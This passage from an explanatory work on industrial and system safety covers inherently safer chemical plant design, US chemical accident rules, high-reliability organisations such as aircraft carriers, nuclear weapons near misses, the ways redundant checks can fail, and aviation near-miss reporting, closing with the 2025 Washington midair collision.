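The Chemical Safety Board had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to compare other ways of making the pesticides. A committee of engineers and other specialists considered four options.

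| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing process | Less wastewater than other methods | Large stock of MIC near homes |
| Make aldicarb without MIC | No exposure of workers to MIC | Possibly a less pure product, and so more exposure to hazardous dust |
| Make MIC as a gas and use it at once | No risk of a catastrophic MIC release into the community | Major redesign and a less pure product |
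| Rearrange the equipment | Less MIC in storage and less risk in moving it around the site | Some MIC still in storage |

No option was best on every count. The committee was asked only to compare the options, so it did not try to choose one. It considered only alternatives that the plant's owners had already evaluated, partly because a full analysis of one typically costs millions of dollars. It found that successive owners had mostly added protections to existing processes instead of changing the processes. The owners had identified methods that would have reduced the stock of MIC, but rejected them because of cost, product purity and technical limits.

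Those could have been good reasons, but the committee found that the companies had never systematically and completely assessed inherently safer processes. Bayer told the committee that such thinking was integral to its safety management, but in practice it depended on the knowledge of whoever was leading each review. The committee warned that the principles might then never become part of the company's shared knowledge, and an engineer's warning about a reactor can be lost in the same way.

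It recommended that specialists work out how to bring formal decision methods into these assessments, and described one called multi-attribute utility theory. In its simplest form, assessors score each option from 0 to 1 on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Suppose, with invented scores, that storing MIC gets 0.2 for community safety and 0.9 for clean water, while using it immediately gets 0.9 and 0.4. If safety has weight *w* and water has weight 1 − *w*, storage scores 0.9 − 0.7*w* and immediate use scores 0.4 + 0.5*w*. Immediate use scores higher when *w* exceeds about 0.42. The method does not determine *w*, and a company and its neighbours may well disagree about it. But using the method would at least require them to state the weight, which Institute's owners did not do in the decades they made this choice.

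### Moving the danger instead of removing it

Critics of inherently safer design object that it may make a plant safer only by moving the danger elsewhere. A company that stops making a toxic intermediate may buy it from a supplier, who stores it near different people and sends it by road. If the company also cuts its stock to a tenth, it may need ten times as many deliveries, each a tenth of the size, and someone has to connect and disconnect a hose for each one. The National Research Council committee warned that reducing a risk in one part of the process could unexpectedly transfer it to another.

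Keeping a smaller stock also leaves the plant with less of a buffer. In the example above, the plant with a full tank can keep running for more than a week after its MIC unit stops, while the plant with the pipe can run for less than four minutes. The design with the pipe holds less toxic material but is much more tightly coupled, in Perrow's terms, and it will shut down more often. Shutdowns lead to restarts, which have their own dangers. After the 2008 explosion at Institute, investigators found weaknesses in the restart procedures of the unit that had exploded.

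Kletz accepted that his designs had drawbacks and called them "aims, not panaceas". His example was Higee, a compact rotating machine for distillation and similar processes. It holds less liquid than the equipment it replaces but has more moving parts, so minimising can conflict with simplifying. He still thought Higee would significantly increase safety "on balance", but he gave no figures to support this.

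His reasoning offers a good answer about buffers. A stock of MIC mainly protects production, and if it runs out, the next stage usually just has to stop. Tight coupling matters less when a failure can release only a little dangerous material. Even if the plant with the pipe had ten times as many leaks as the plant with the tank, each a thousandth of the size, it would release only a hundredth as much overall. The answer fails if stopping is itself dangerous, for example because the next reaction needs a steady supply to stay under control. The designers then need a harmless buffer, such as a store of the finished product or a reaction that can safely wait.

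The objection about transport is harder to dismiss, but it applies to relocating a chemical, not to eliminating it. Making MIC and using it on the same site means that none has to be transported. Anyone who claims that a design is safer should therefore count the chemical everywhere it is present, including the supplier's tanks and the lorries that deliver it.

Kletz was puzzled by how slowly companies adopted his ideas. Higee distillation equipment was safer and could halve the capital cost, yet very few units were in use, even at the company that had invented it. Distillation was a small part of the cost of most projects, so no project manager wanted to risk a delay for a small saving. Companies had also reorganised around separate businesses, so there might be no central department left to pay for a trial.

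### Do more complex plants have more accidents?

Kletz relied on engineering arguments and individual cases. Testing whether simpler plants have fewer accidents requires comparing many plants. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that very few tests of Perrow's theory had been done since his book appeared. Frederick Wolf carried out the best-known tests, on American oil refineries.

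*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes how Wolf measured refinery complexity in his doctoral dissertation. Wolf modelled each refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes linking them, and the points where pipes met or where operators controlled flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index that represented the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions.

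In *Normal accident theory validated*, a later study of 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997, Wolf (2002) examined coupling. He tested whether a refinery's available resources were related to its reliability, measured by how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. He found a relationship with a p-value of .01, meaning that one at least this strong would appear by chance in about one in a hundred such studies if none existed. He suggested that managers can create tight coupling through their budgets, even where the process doesn't require it. If so, a company could loosen the coupling of an existing plant by spending more on it, without waiting for a new design.

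These results favour Perrow, but "validated" is too strong a word. A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, and better-funded refineries may differ in other ways, such as the age of their equipment. Counting releases also mixes system accidents with component failures. A refinery with twice as many pipes, each leaking independently, would have twice as many releases even with no unforeseen interactions. Sammarco adds that Wolf's index applies only to refineries.

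Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, tried to develop a more general measure. He worked on safety in mines, where computer-controlled machines had sometimes moved unexpectedly and injured or killed people. He drew a system's requirements as a graph, with an arrow wherever one variable depended on another, and calculated 15 measures from it. One was the number of independent paths through the graph, which ranges from one for a row of dominoes to many for a heavily interconnected system.

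He tested the measures on a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated system for controlling office lights. Thirty-two volunteers carried out three sets of tasks with both versions, half of them in the reverse order, and rated how predictable, observable and usable each was. He discarded four people's answers, which were almost uniformly high and did not match what observers had seen. On the first set of tasks, the median score for predictability was 4.38 out of 5 for the simpler version and 2.42 for the complex one. The median scores for observability were closer, at 4.38 and 3.79. Five of the 15 measures correlated with the ratings, and a count of independent paths had the strongest correlation.

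The simpler system was therefore also easier to see into, which is evidence that simplifying a system can make it more transparent to its operators. But Sammarco tested only one system, most of his volunteers had technical jobs, and no accidents occurred. He measured whether people found the system confusing, which is one step in Perrow's argument, and he said the measures could not predict outcomes.

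### American rules in 2026

The US government has changed its mind several times about whether to require companies to look for safer alternatives. The EPA's Risk Management Program, which dates from 1996, covers more than 11,000 sites that hold certain toxic or flammable substances. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), the Obama administration added a requirement in 2017 that some industries analyse safer technologies, the first Trump administration rescinded it in 2019 before it took effect, and the Biden administration reinstated it in 2024. Companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply.

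Even the 2024 rule does not require anyone to remove a hazard. It requires refineries and chemical plants in the programme's most demanding tier to analyse the alternatives. Some of them must also assess whether an inherently safer design is practicable, but all they have to install is one passive measure, or active and procedural measures that protect people about as well.

In February 2026 the EPA proposed to drop these duties for existing plants. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) explains that companies in every industry would have to analyse alternatives, but only for new processes. The agency argues that this analysis works best at the design stage, which is fair as engineering, since moving a valve on a drawing costs almost nothing. But Institute handled MIC for more than four decades, and a rule limited to new processes would never have required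 its owners to reconsider doing so.

The EPA also argues that the older rules were working, because reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026). The agency expects its proposal to save companies more than $230 million a year. The fall is encouraging, but a count of mostly smaller accidents is weak evidence about the chance of another Bhopal. Critics quoted in The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters* point to the estimated 177 million Americans who live where an accident at a high-risk site could affect them.

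The proposal would also reduce transparency to the public. Under the 2024 rule, companies must give members of the public information about chemical hazards on request. The EPA would replace this duty with an online database that has no map and allows searches only by county or facility name. It cites security, which also led Congress in 1999 to restrict public access to companies' analyses of how far a release could spread. The concern is reasonable, because attackers as well as neighbours can use a list of dangerous tanks, but it applies most to sites that still hold large stocks of hazardous chemicals.

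The Office of Management and Budget still lists the rule as a proposal, and Mondaq reported in early 2026 that the EPA expected to publish a final version late that year. The 2024 duties remain due in May 2027 unless that version takes effect first.

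## Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons: can good organisation make up for complexity?

A chemical company can sometimes stop storing a poison, but a navy that wants aircraft carriers has to put fuel, bombs and running jet engines on one crowded deck. When a hazard has to stay, safety depends on how well people organise themselves around it. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to have managed this. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they were looking for ones that could easily have failed but had not. They chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers, the federal air traffic control system and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian power company.

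### What the Berkeley group saw at sea

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe their time aboard two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise. By ordinary standards, both should have been dangerously confused. Almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so, and half the officers left each year. The work had developed through trial and error, and the researchers thought probably nobody in the Navy knew all of it. When one of the researchers tried arranging the model aircraft that the crew used for planning, he or she jammed the deck so badly that, on the real ship, sailors would have had to push an aircraft overboard to clear it.

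The Navy coped partly through constant training. All but the most junior people aboard were teaching one job while learning another. The researchers came to think that crew turnover helped, because newcomers questioned procedures that long-serving petty officers then had to defend. Training took time at sea, which costs money. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparations, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

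Authority also worked differently in practice than on paper. The lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to stop flight operations if he saw a danger, without asking first. His superiors might criticise his judgement later, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right. Roberts describes a wider pattern in which routine decisions follow rank, while emergency decisions move to whoever has the expertise. Perrow thought this combination of central and local control was impossible. The Berkeley group also found people unusually willing to report errors, and Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, note that the organisations rewarded them for it.

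The group's best example of redundancy is the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft. Four engines control the cables, and the crew must set each one for the aircraft's weight and speed. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear off the aircraft's tailhook, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand, two other stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people listen in. By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, or about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew members guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years.

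This record is impressive but limited as evidence. No losses in a million settings is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million. More importantly, the Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time. The researchers could therefore count accidents but not near misses, so they could not tell how often the first person made a mistake or how much the later checks contributed.

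Civil air traffic controllers relied much more on slack than aircraft carriers did. Rochlin and colleagues contrast the carriers, which worked close to their limits, with the controllers, who kept aircraft a fixed distance apart, such as five miles, and rarely changed jobs or equipment. The term "high reliability organisation" therefore covered one group that used wide margins and another that managed with narrower ones through practice.

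### Five principles

Karl Weick, a psychologist who joined the project early, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe and others to condense its findings into five principles. The practices in the table come from Dekker and colleagues and from the carriers.

| Principle | Meaning | A practice |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small failures as warnings about the whole system | After one lapse, look for the same weakness elsewhere |
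| Reluctance to simplify | Distrust the first easy explanation | Hire people with unusual backgrounds and rotate jobs |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a shared picture of what is happening now | Many people listen to the same radio channels for anything out of place |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to contain errors as well as prevent them | Keep older equipment and skills in use, so that work can continue without electricity |
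| Deference to expertise | Let knowledge outrank seniority when necessary | A junior deckhand can stop flights |

The second principle concerns how people interpret events and has little to do with simplification as engineers use the term. An organisation could follow it and still simplify its plant, for example by removing valves.

None of this shows that adopting the five habits makes an organisation safe. La Porte warned in 1996 that the traits the group had found might be necessary but not sufficient. Roberts acknowledges that most of the research picks organisations because they are, or ought to be, reliable. To learn whether the habits made those organisations reliable, researchers would also have to look for them in comparable organisations with bad records. If those organisations rotated jobs and praised error reports just as often, something else would have to explain the difference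 in reliability.

### A harder test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan examined how the US military handled nuclear weapons during the Cold War, a case that should have favoured the optimists. The military's commands had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid an accident. But they also had to meet two conflicting demands, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never dilemma". The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Sagan writes that political leaders wanted forces able to strike a vast range of targets at a moment's notice, every day of the year. They also wanted no weapon ever to go off by accident or without authority. Keeping weapons ready to launch makes the first demand easier to meet and the second harder.

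No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Air Force test-fired an Atlas missile over the Pacific. It had planned and approved the flight in advance, and nobody stopped it. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, observes that Moscow fortunately had no early warning satellite at the time. It leaves open whether the base commander failed to see the danger or wanted to send the Kremlin a message.

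In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan discusses the accident in a chapter on redundancy because the bomber was a safeguard. Thule had a large radar for detecting Soviet missiles, and if the base stopped communicating, the crew of a bomber circling nearby could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a cable had merely failed. But if the bomber had crashed onto the base and one of its weapons had detonated, the radar, the communications and the bomber's crew would all have been destroyed at once, which would have looked very much like the start of a war to commanders in the United States.

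In the third case, in 1979, missile warning computers reported a major Soviet attack. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), data from a training tape had entered the system just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station, and the United States took the first steps towards retaliation. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and stood the forces down.

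These incidents do not settle the argument because, as Leveson and colleagues point out, one reader can take Sagan's collection as proof of luck and another as proof of a robust system. The details of each incident are more helpful than the number of incidents. In 1979 the satellites and radars provided an independent check because the training tape had not affected them. At Thule, a single crash could have destroyed both the early-warning radar and the bomber that was monitoring it.

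Sagan was also pessimistic about learning. Senior officers and officials have programmes and careers to protect, so after a scare they have a political interest in blaming an operator and leaving the policy alone. Operators who expect blame leave mistakes out of their reports, and investigators then work from a faulty record. Secrecy keeps what is recorded from other commands and from outsiders who might ask awkward questions. Rewarding sailors who report their own mistakes removes the operator's motive for silence, but it does little when the embarrassing fact concerns a policy that their superiors approved.

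### When another check makes things worse

Sagan later generalised the lesson of Thule. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials and experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that more guards could increase the danger, for three reasons. The first is that failures can share a cause, which he calls a common-mode error.

Suppose each check fails with probability *p*, and a fraction *b* of those failures comes from a cause that disables every check at once. The remaining failures are independent. With *n* checks, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

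*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ

If two checks each fail 1 time in 100 and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, both checks fail together about 1 time in 925 (0.001 + 0.000081), instead of the 1 in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of that risk.

A third check barely helps. If all three were independent, they would fail together once in a million times, but with the shared cause they fail together about once in 999. Two checks with half the shared fraction would fail together about once in 1,700, so an organisation in this position gains far more by making its checks different from each other than by adding another. For this reason, it was sensible for the Navy to have separate arresting-gear crews. Rochlin and colleagues note that with this arrangement, only a mistake in the control tower could make all the settings wrong together.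 The same calculation applies to two AI models that share a blind spot.

Even this formula assumes that an extra check brings no new danger. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses aircraft engines to illustrate Sagan's point that it can. Each added engine makes it less likely that every engine will stop, but more likely that at least one will catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, an extra guard helps to fight off intruders but might be working for them.

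Sagan's second problem is shirking. People may watch less carefully when they know that someone else is also watching, so guards, unlike pumps, may become less reliable when another is added. The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they believe that the backup will protect them, as NASA's managers did with Challenger's second O-ring.

Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation in which officials hire guards whenever security seems too low. When the number of people screening and supervising the guards stayed fixed, more infiltrators got in. Security improved at first, then fell again before it reached the target, and the officials responded by hiring more guards. Shirking cancelled some of the benefit of the new guards and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation on its own did not make the system backfire, though it left less margin against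 an insider. The results imply that screening has to grow with hiring, but they depend on the model's assumptions because the simulation used no records from real guard forces.

### How strong are these effects?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees with Sagan that guards affect each other's performance, but shows that much depends on numbers nobody has measured. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 whenever a guard is added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from those assumptions.

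| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's assumption implies that the site should stop at two guards and that six provide no benefit. Under the mildest version of shirking, the sixth guard does almost no harm. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not think effectiveness collapses after a handful of guards.

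Bunn adds that having more guards can also improve each guard's performance. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. It could also have enough people to require that two always be present at critical points, which would make it harder for a traitor to act. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty probably would not be. Bunn proposes settling the matter with data from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already had to stage. These data would be much better evidence than anyone's choice of curve, although guards who know they are in a test may shirk less than usual.

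Defenders of high reliability research could also reply to Sagan that nuclear commands arguably never qualified as high reliability organisations. Rochlin's criteria, which Roberts lists, include that such an organisation cannot easily trade safety against capacity and that people notice and criticise any decline almost immediately. Nuclear commands accepted extra danger for readiness, and secrecy hid their lapses from the public. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful. If an organisation loses the label whenever its safety suffers, the theory cannot predict which organisations will remain safe. The criterion about criticism is more informative, since it implies that good internal habits depend partly on outsiders being able to see the results.

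### Reliable but unsafe

Leveson and colleagues think that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A reliable component does what its designers specified, while a safe system avoids unacceptable losses, and a system can have either property without the other. When the Mars Polar Lander's legs deployed during its descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers had expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed although every part had worked as specified, and a second copy of the software would also have shut down the engines.

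This is a good objection to redundancy, which mainly protects against parts that fail at random. It also weakens Perrow's definitions, which assume that an accident begins with a failed part, although his idea of an unforeseen interaction describes the lander well. Leveson and colleagues propose their own method, which treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system.

They also argue that the Berkeley group studied easier cases than it realised. A deckhand can safely have the power to stop a landing because he can only move the system towards a safe state. The pilot flies round and tries again, usually in nearly empty sky. The same manoeuvre can be hazardous at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Local authority works on the carrier partly because the carrier has slack that a busy airport does not.

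La Porte and a colleague, Paula Consolini, themselves gave some support to this view in 1991, when they wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Perrow defined complex systems as ones in which people lack that kind of knowledge. Dulac and colleagues conclude that carriers and air traffic control are safe for the reasons Perrow would give, and that they offer little guidance for something like the space shuttle, where engineers had tried for two decades without fully understanding why foam fell off the fuel tank.

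The 1987 article describes a crew whose members each knew part of the work, on a deck where fuelled aircraft and live weapons stood close together. A pilot may have time to abort a landing and try again, but someone who drops a tool near a running engine may have no time to correct the mistake. The carriers seem to have combined loosely coupled landings with a tightly coupled deck, where the crew's habits mattered more.

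The critics have a stronger argument about goals. The Berkeley group watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. Dulac and colleagues suggest that carriers perform less well in combat conditions, and cite the grounding of the Enterprise and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by another American warship, the Vincennes. The Enterprise is a poor example of this, because Rochlin and colleagues place the grounding off San Diego and thought an unusually difficult exercise might have contributed. If so, one of the ships they had studied got into trouble in peacetime when the Navy asked too much of its crew at once.

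### Decisions made before the crew arrives

The Vincennes accident is also central to Ding's criticism of both schools. On 3 July 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Its combat system, Aegis, had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking plane might. The official investigation blamed human error under stress. Ding looks further back, to the contractor RCA in the 1970s. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so the operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with similar equipment in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator for this rate.

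Ding attributes this to the "waterfall" method of development. The customer fixes the requirements, the contractor designs and builds the software, and users test it near the end, when the basic design is too expensive to change. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed his team's requirements document with them in a single meeting of a few hours. The investigators' 153-page report on the shooting refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Ding writes that military officers usually staff such inquiries and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. Sagan described much the same political obstacle to learning.

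Two of Ding's other cases fit his argument even better. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Army had already seen in training that the system had trouble telling friend from foe. In 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen controls allowed several stations to take over the steering in backup mode, and the crew lost track of which station controlled what. The captain had often used that mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. This departure from the usual procedure made a collision more likely, although high reliability researchers admire operators who know when to make such departures. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly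 preferred mechanical controls.

The Vincennes case is more ambiguous, because an unforeseen interaction may also have contributed. In one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new tracking number and reassigned the old one to a Navy plane landing on a distant carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would have received data on an aircraft that really was descending. Ding replies that the software should have alerted operators to the change. I agree, but the need for that alert was much easier to recognise after the accident.

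For contrast, Ding describes the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. The unit built its tools in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the surge of flights overloaded the planning tool, programmers fixed it within 12 hours with help from staff in touch with its users.

Ding has shown convincingly that some "operator errors" began in a contractor's office years earlier. It is less clear that the waterfall method explains military accidents in general. Developers used it for most American military software, including systems that never had a notable accident, so finding it behind three accidents is not surprising. The Kabul operation lasted 17 days, and Ding acknowledges that one mission cannot establish a long-term safety record. A stronger study would compare similar systems built with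 each method over several years of use.

Leveson and colleagues also think carriers were manageable partly because their equipment changed slowly enough for crews to learn it thoroughly. Ding's remedy conflicts with this condition, since software that developers revise every few weeks gives users more influence over the design but less time to get used to the result. Ding accepts that continuous revision may be unsuitable for nuclear command and control, where faults need to be found before use.

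## Airline incident reporting, and the 2025 collision over Washington

The Navy did not record wrong arresting-gear settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody could study those near misses. American civil aviation has collected reports of near misses since 1976. Hospitals have copied its system, and some people now want to copy it for AI. A crash led to the system's creation, and another airline's pilots had narrowly avoided the same kind of accident six weeks before it.

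### A warning that did not reach every airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was heading for Dulles airport, outside Washington, through cloud and turbulence. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 miles out, on a route with no clearly defined minimum altitudes. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, the captain remarked, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," and the first officer replied, "Start down." The chart showed 1,800 feet only for a later part of the approach. The Flight Safety Foundation records that the aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles west of Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

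A United Airlines crew had almost hit the same mountain on the same approach. The pilots used United's new anonymous reporting programme to describe the ambiguous chart. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts that United warned its other pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. United therefore handled its near miss much better than Babcock and Wilcox later handled Dunn's memo about the reactor at Davis-Besse. But telling the FAA was not enough, because no one had an accepted way to get such a warning to every other airline quickly. The FAA had also known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terms, but had not resolved the confusion.

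### How a confidential report works

The FAA announced a national reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA paid NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a report of what happened, with the reporter's name and contact details on a detachable strip. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may call the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and removes names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. By 1996, NASA had processed more than 338,000 reports and said it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality.

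When a report describes a hazard that needs fixing soon, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or another organisation that can fix it. Alerts in 1996 covered ambiguous taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana and a fault in a Boeing 747's autopilot. NASA issued more than 2,500 alerts in the first twenty years, about one for every 135 reports. It also publishes a monthly bulletin of lessons for pilots, but it cannot require anyone to act on the alerts or the bulletin.

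The stamped strip proves that the reporter filed. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence. NASA also passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names. The system is therefore mainly for learning about near misses.

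The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. The FAA must respond to the recommendations but may refuse them. This separation lets investigators criticise FAA rules they did not write, but it also means that a hazard the Board has correctly identified can remain for years.

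### Did sharing data make flying safer?

American airlines had a run of fatal crashes in the 1990s. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, recalls in AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) that accidents were almost becoming normal and that government and industry decided they had to work together. One result was the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a voluntary group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions that set out to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent in ten years. Its experts sorted past accidents by type, listed measures that might have prevented them and chose those they expected to improve safety most for the effort required. The members then agreed to adopt these measures.

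The work later drew on a shared pool of flight-recorder data and pilots' reports, called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Randolph says organisations needed protection from enforcement before they would trust such an arrangement.

The team credits this work, along with new aircraft and regulations, with cutting the fatality risk of American commercial flying by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. After February 2009, no American airline had a crash that killed dozens of people until January 2025.

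It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from sharing data. Soon after the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and better versions followed. These devices work whether or not anyone files a report. Engines and training improved too. The team also began counting after several bad years, so accident rates would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. There was no similar group of American airlines outside the programme to compare with, which was also the problem with INPO and the nuclear plants.

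A better test would compare airlines that joined the data pool early with similar ones that joined late. It would count frequent events such as ground-proximity warnings, because crashes are too rare. It is still plausible that sharing helped, since the team could hardly have chosen its measures well without good accident records. But the industry-wide record can't show whether the pool would catch the next hazard, and the pool did not catch the one near Washington before the 2025 collision.

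### The night of 29 January 2025

Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport lies beside the Potomac River. Helicopters followed a charted path along the river, Route 4, which passed under the approach to runway 33, one of the airport's shorter runways. According to NTSB (2025), a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet could be only about 75 feet below a landing airliner, and closer if it strayed from the east bank.

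Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, sets out the Board's analysis. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters that evening, although enough staff were present to split the work. He asked the crew of American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita, to land on runway 33 instead of the main runway, and they agreed.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the crew of an Army Black Hawk helicopter that the jet was "circling" to runway 33, but poor radio reception cut out the word "circling". Five airliners were approaching from the south in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the traffic in sight and asked for "visual separation", which meant that his crew would keep clear of the jet by eye, and the controller approved.

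About 20 seconds before the collision, an alarm sounded in the tower, and the controller asked whether the helicopter had the jet in sight. He then told it to pass behind the jet, but at that moment someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words. The instructor again said he could see the jet. The two aircraft collided at 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet's pilots appear to have seen the helicopter about one second before impact, and the helicopter's crew never knew a collision was coming.

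Several other safeguards failed to help:

| Safeguard | Why it did not prevent the collision |
|---|---|
| A second controller assisting the first | She was writing down what the helicopters were doing |
| The tower's conflict alarm | Controllers heard it often. The Board cites an estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of such alarms are nuisances |
| The jet's collision-avoidance system | It warned of traffic, but its designers had suppressed commands to climb or descend below 900 feet to avoid false alarms |
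| Hearing the other crew on the radio | Helicopters and aeroplanes transmitted on separate frequencies |
| The route's 200-foot ceiling | Army pilots did not know how far their altimeters could be wrong |

The first two safeguards were not independent. Combining the two control positions gave both controllers more to do at the same time, so one decision weakened both checks. The two crews' visual checks were not independent either. Each crew was supposed to be able to see the other aircraft, but darkness and city lights made both hard to pick out. The Board cites a model in which pilots closing at 120 knots in daylight reach an 85 per cent chance of spotting another aircraft only 12 seconds before a collision.

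Air traffic control near Reagan airport was tightly coupled, although Dulac and colleagues use air traffic control as their example of a system with slack. Controllers there had let aircraft fly much closer together, relying on pilots' promises to watch for other aircraft, so that more could get through.

The collision does not fit Perrow's definitions of a normal accident well, although the blocked words and suppressed commands make it look like one. The Board found no mechanical failure in either aircraft, and the central interaction is hard to call unforeseen, since controllers in the airport's tower had been trying to move the helicopter route for years.

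### Who had the data

After the collision, investigators found several records of close approaches. They measured different things, so the numbers in the table cannot be added together.

| Record | What it showed near the airport | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports, 2020 to 2024 | About 18 close calls a year between helicopters and aeroplanes | Airlines and the FAA reviewed such reports |
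| An automated FAA system, October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 times a month, the two came within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | The FAA had it, but the airline and the Army did not |
| FAA radar data, 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 times a month, helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane | The FAA did not use it to track close approaches |
| Army pilots' reports | No near collisions | Army pilots rarely used the reporting systems |

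The automated system recorded 15,214 events, or about one for every 62 of the 944,179 commercial flights in and out. KBIA (2025) reports that in 85 of them the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. AVweb's *NTSB Issues 'Urgent' Call to Prohibit DCA Helo Traffic* reports that from 2011 to 2024, a helicopter triggered a collision-avoidance command in an airliner about once a month. Two-thirds of these events happened at night, as did the collision, and in more than half, as in the collision, the helicopter may have been above its maximum altitude.

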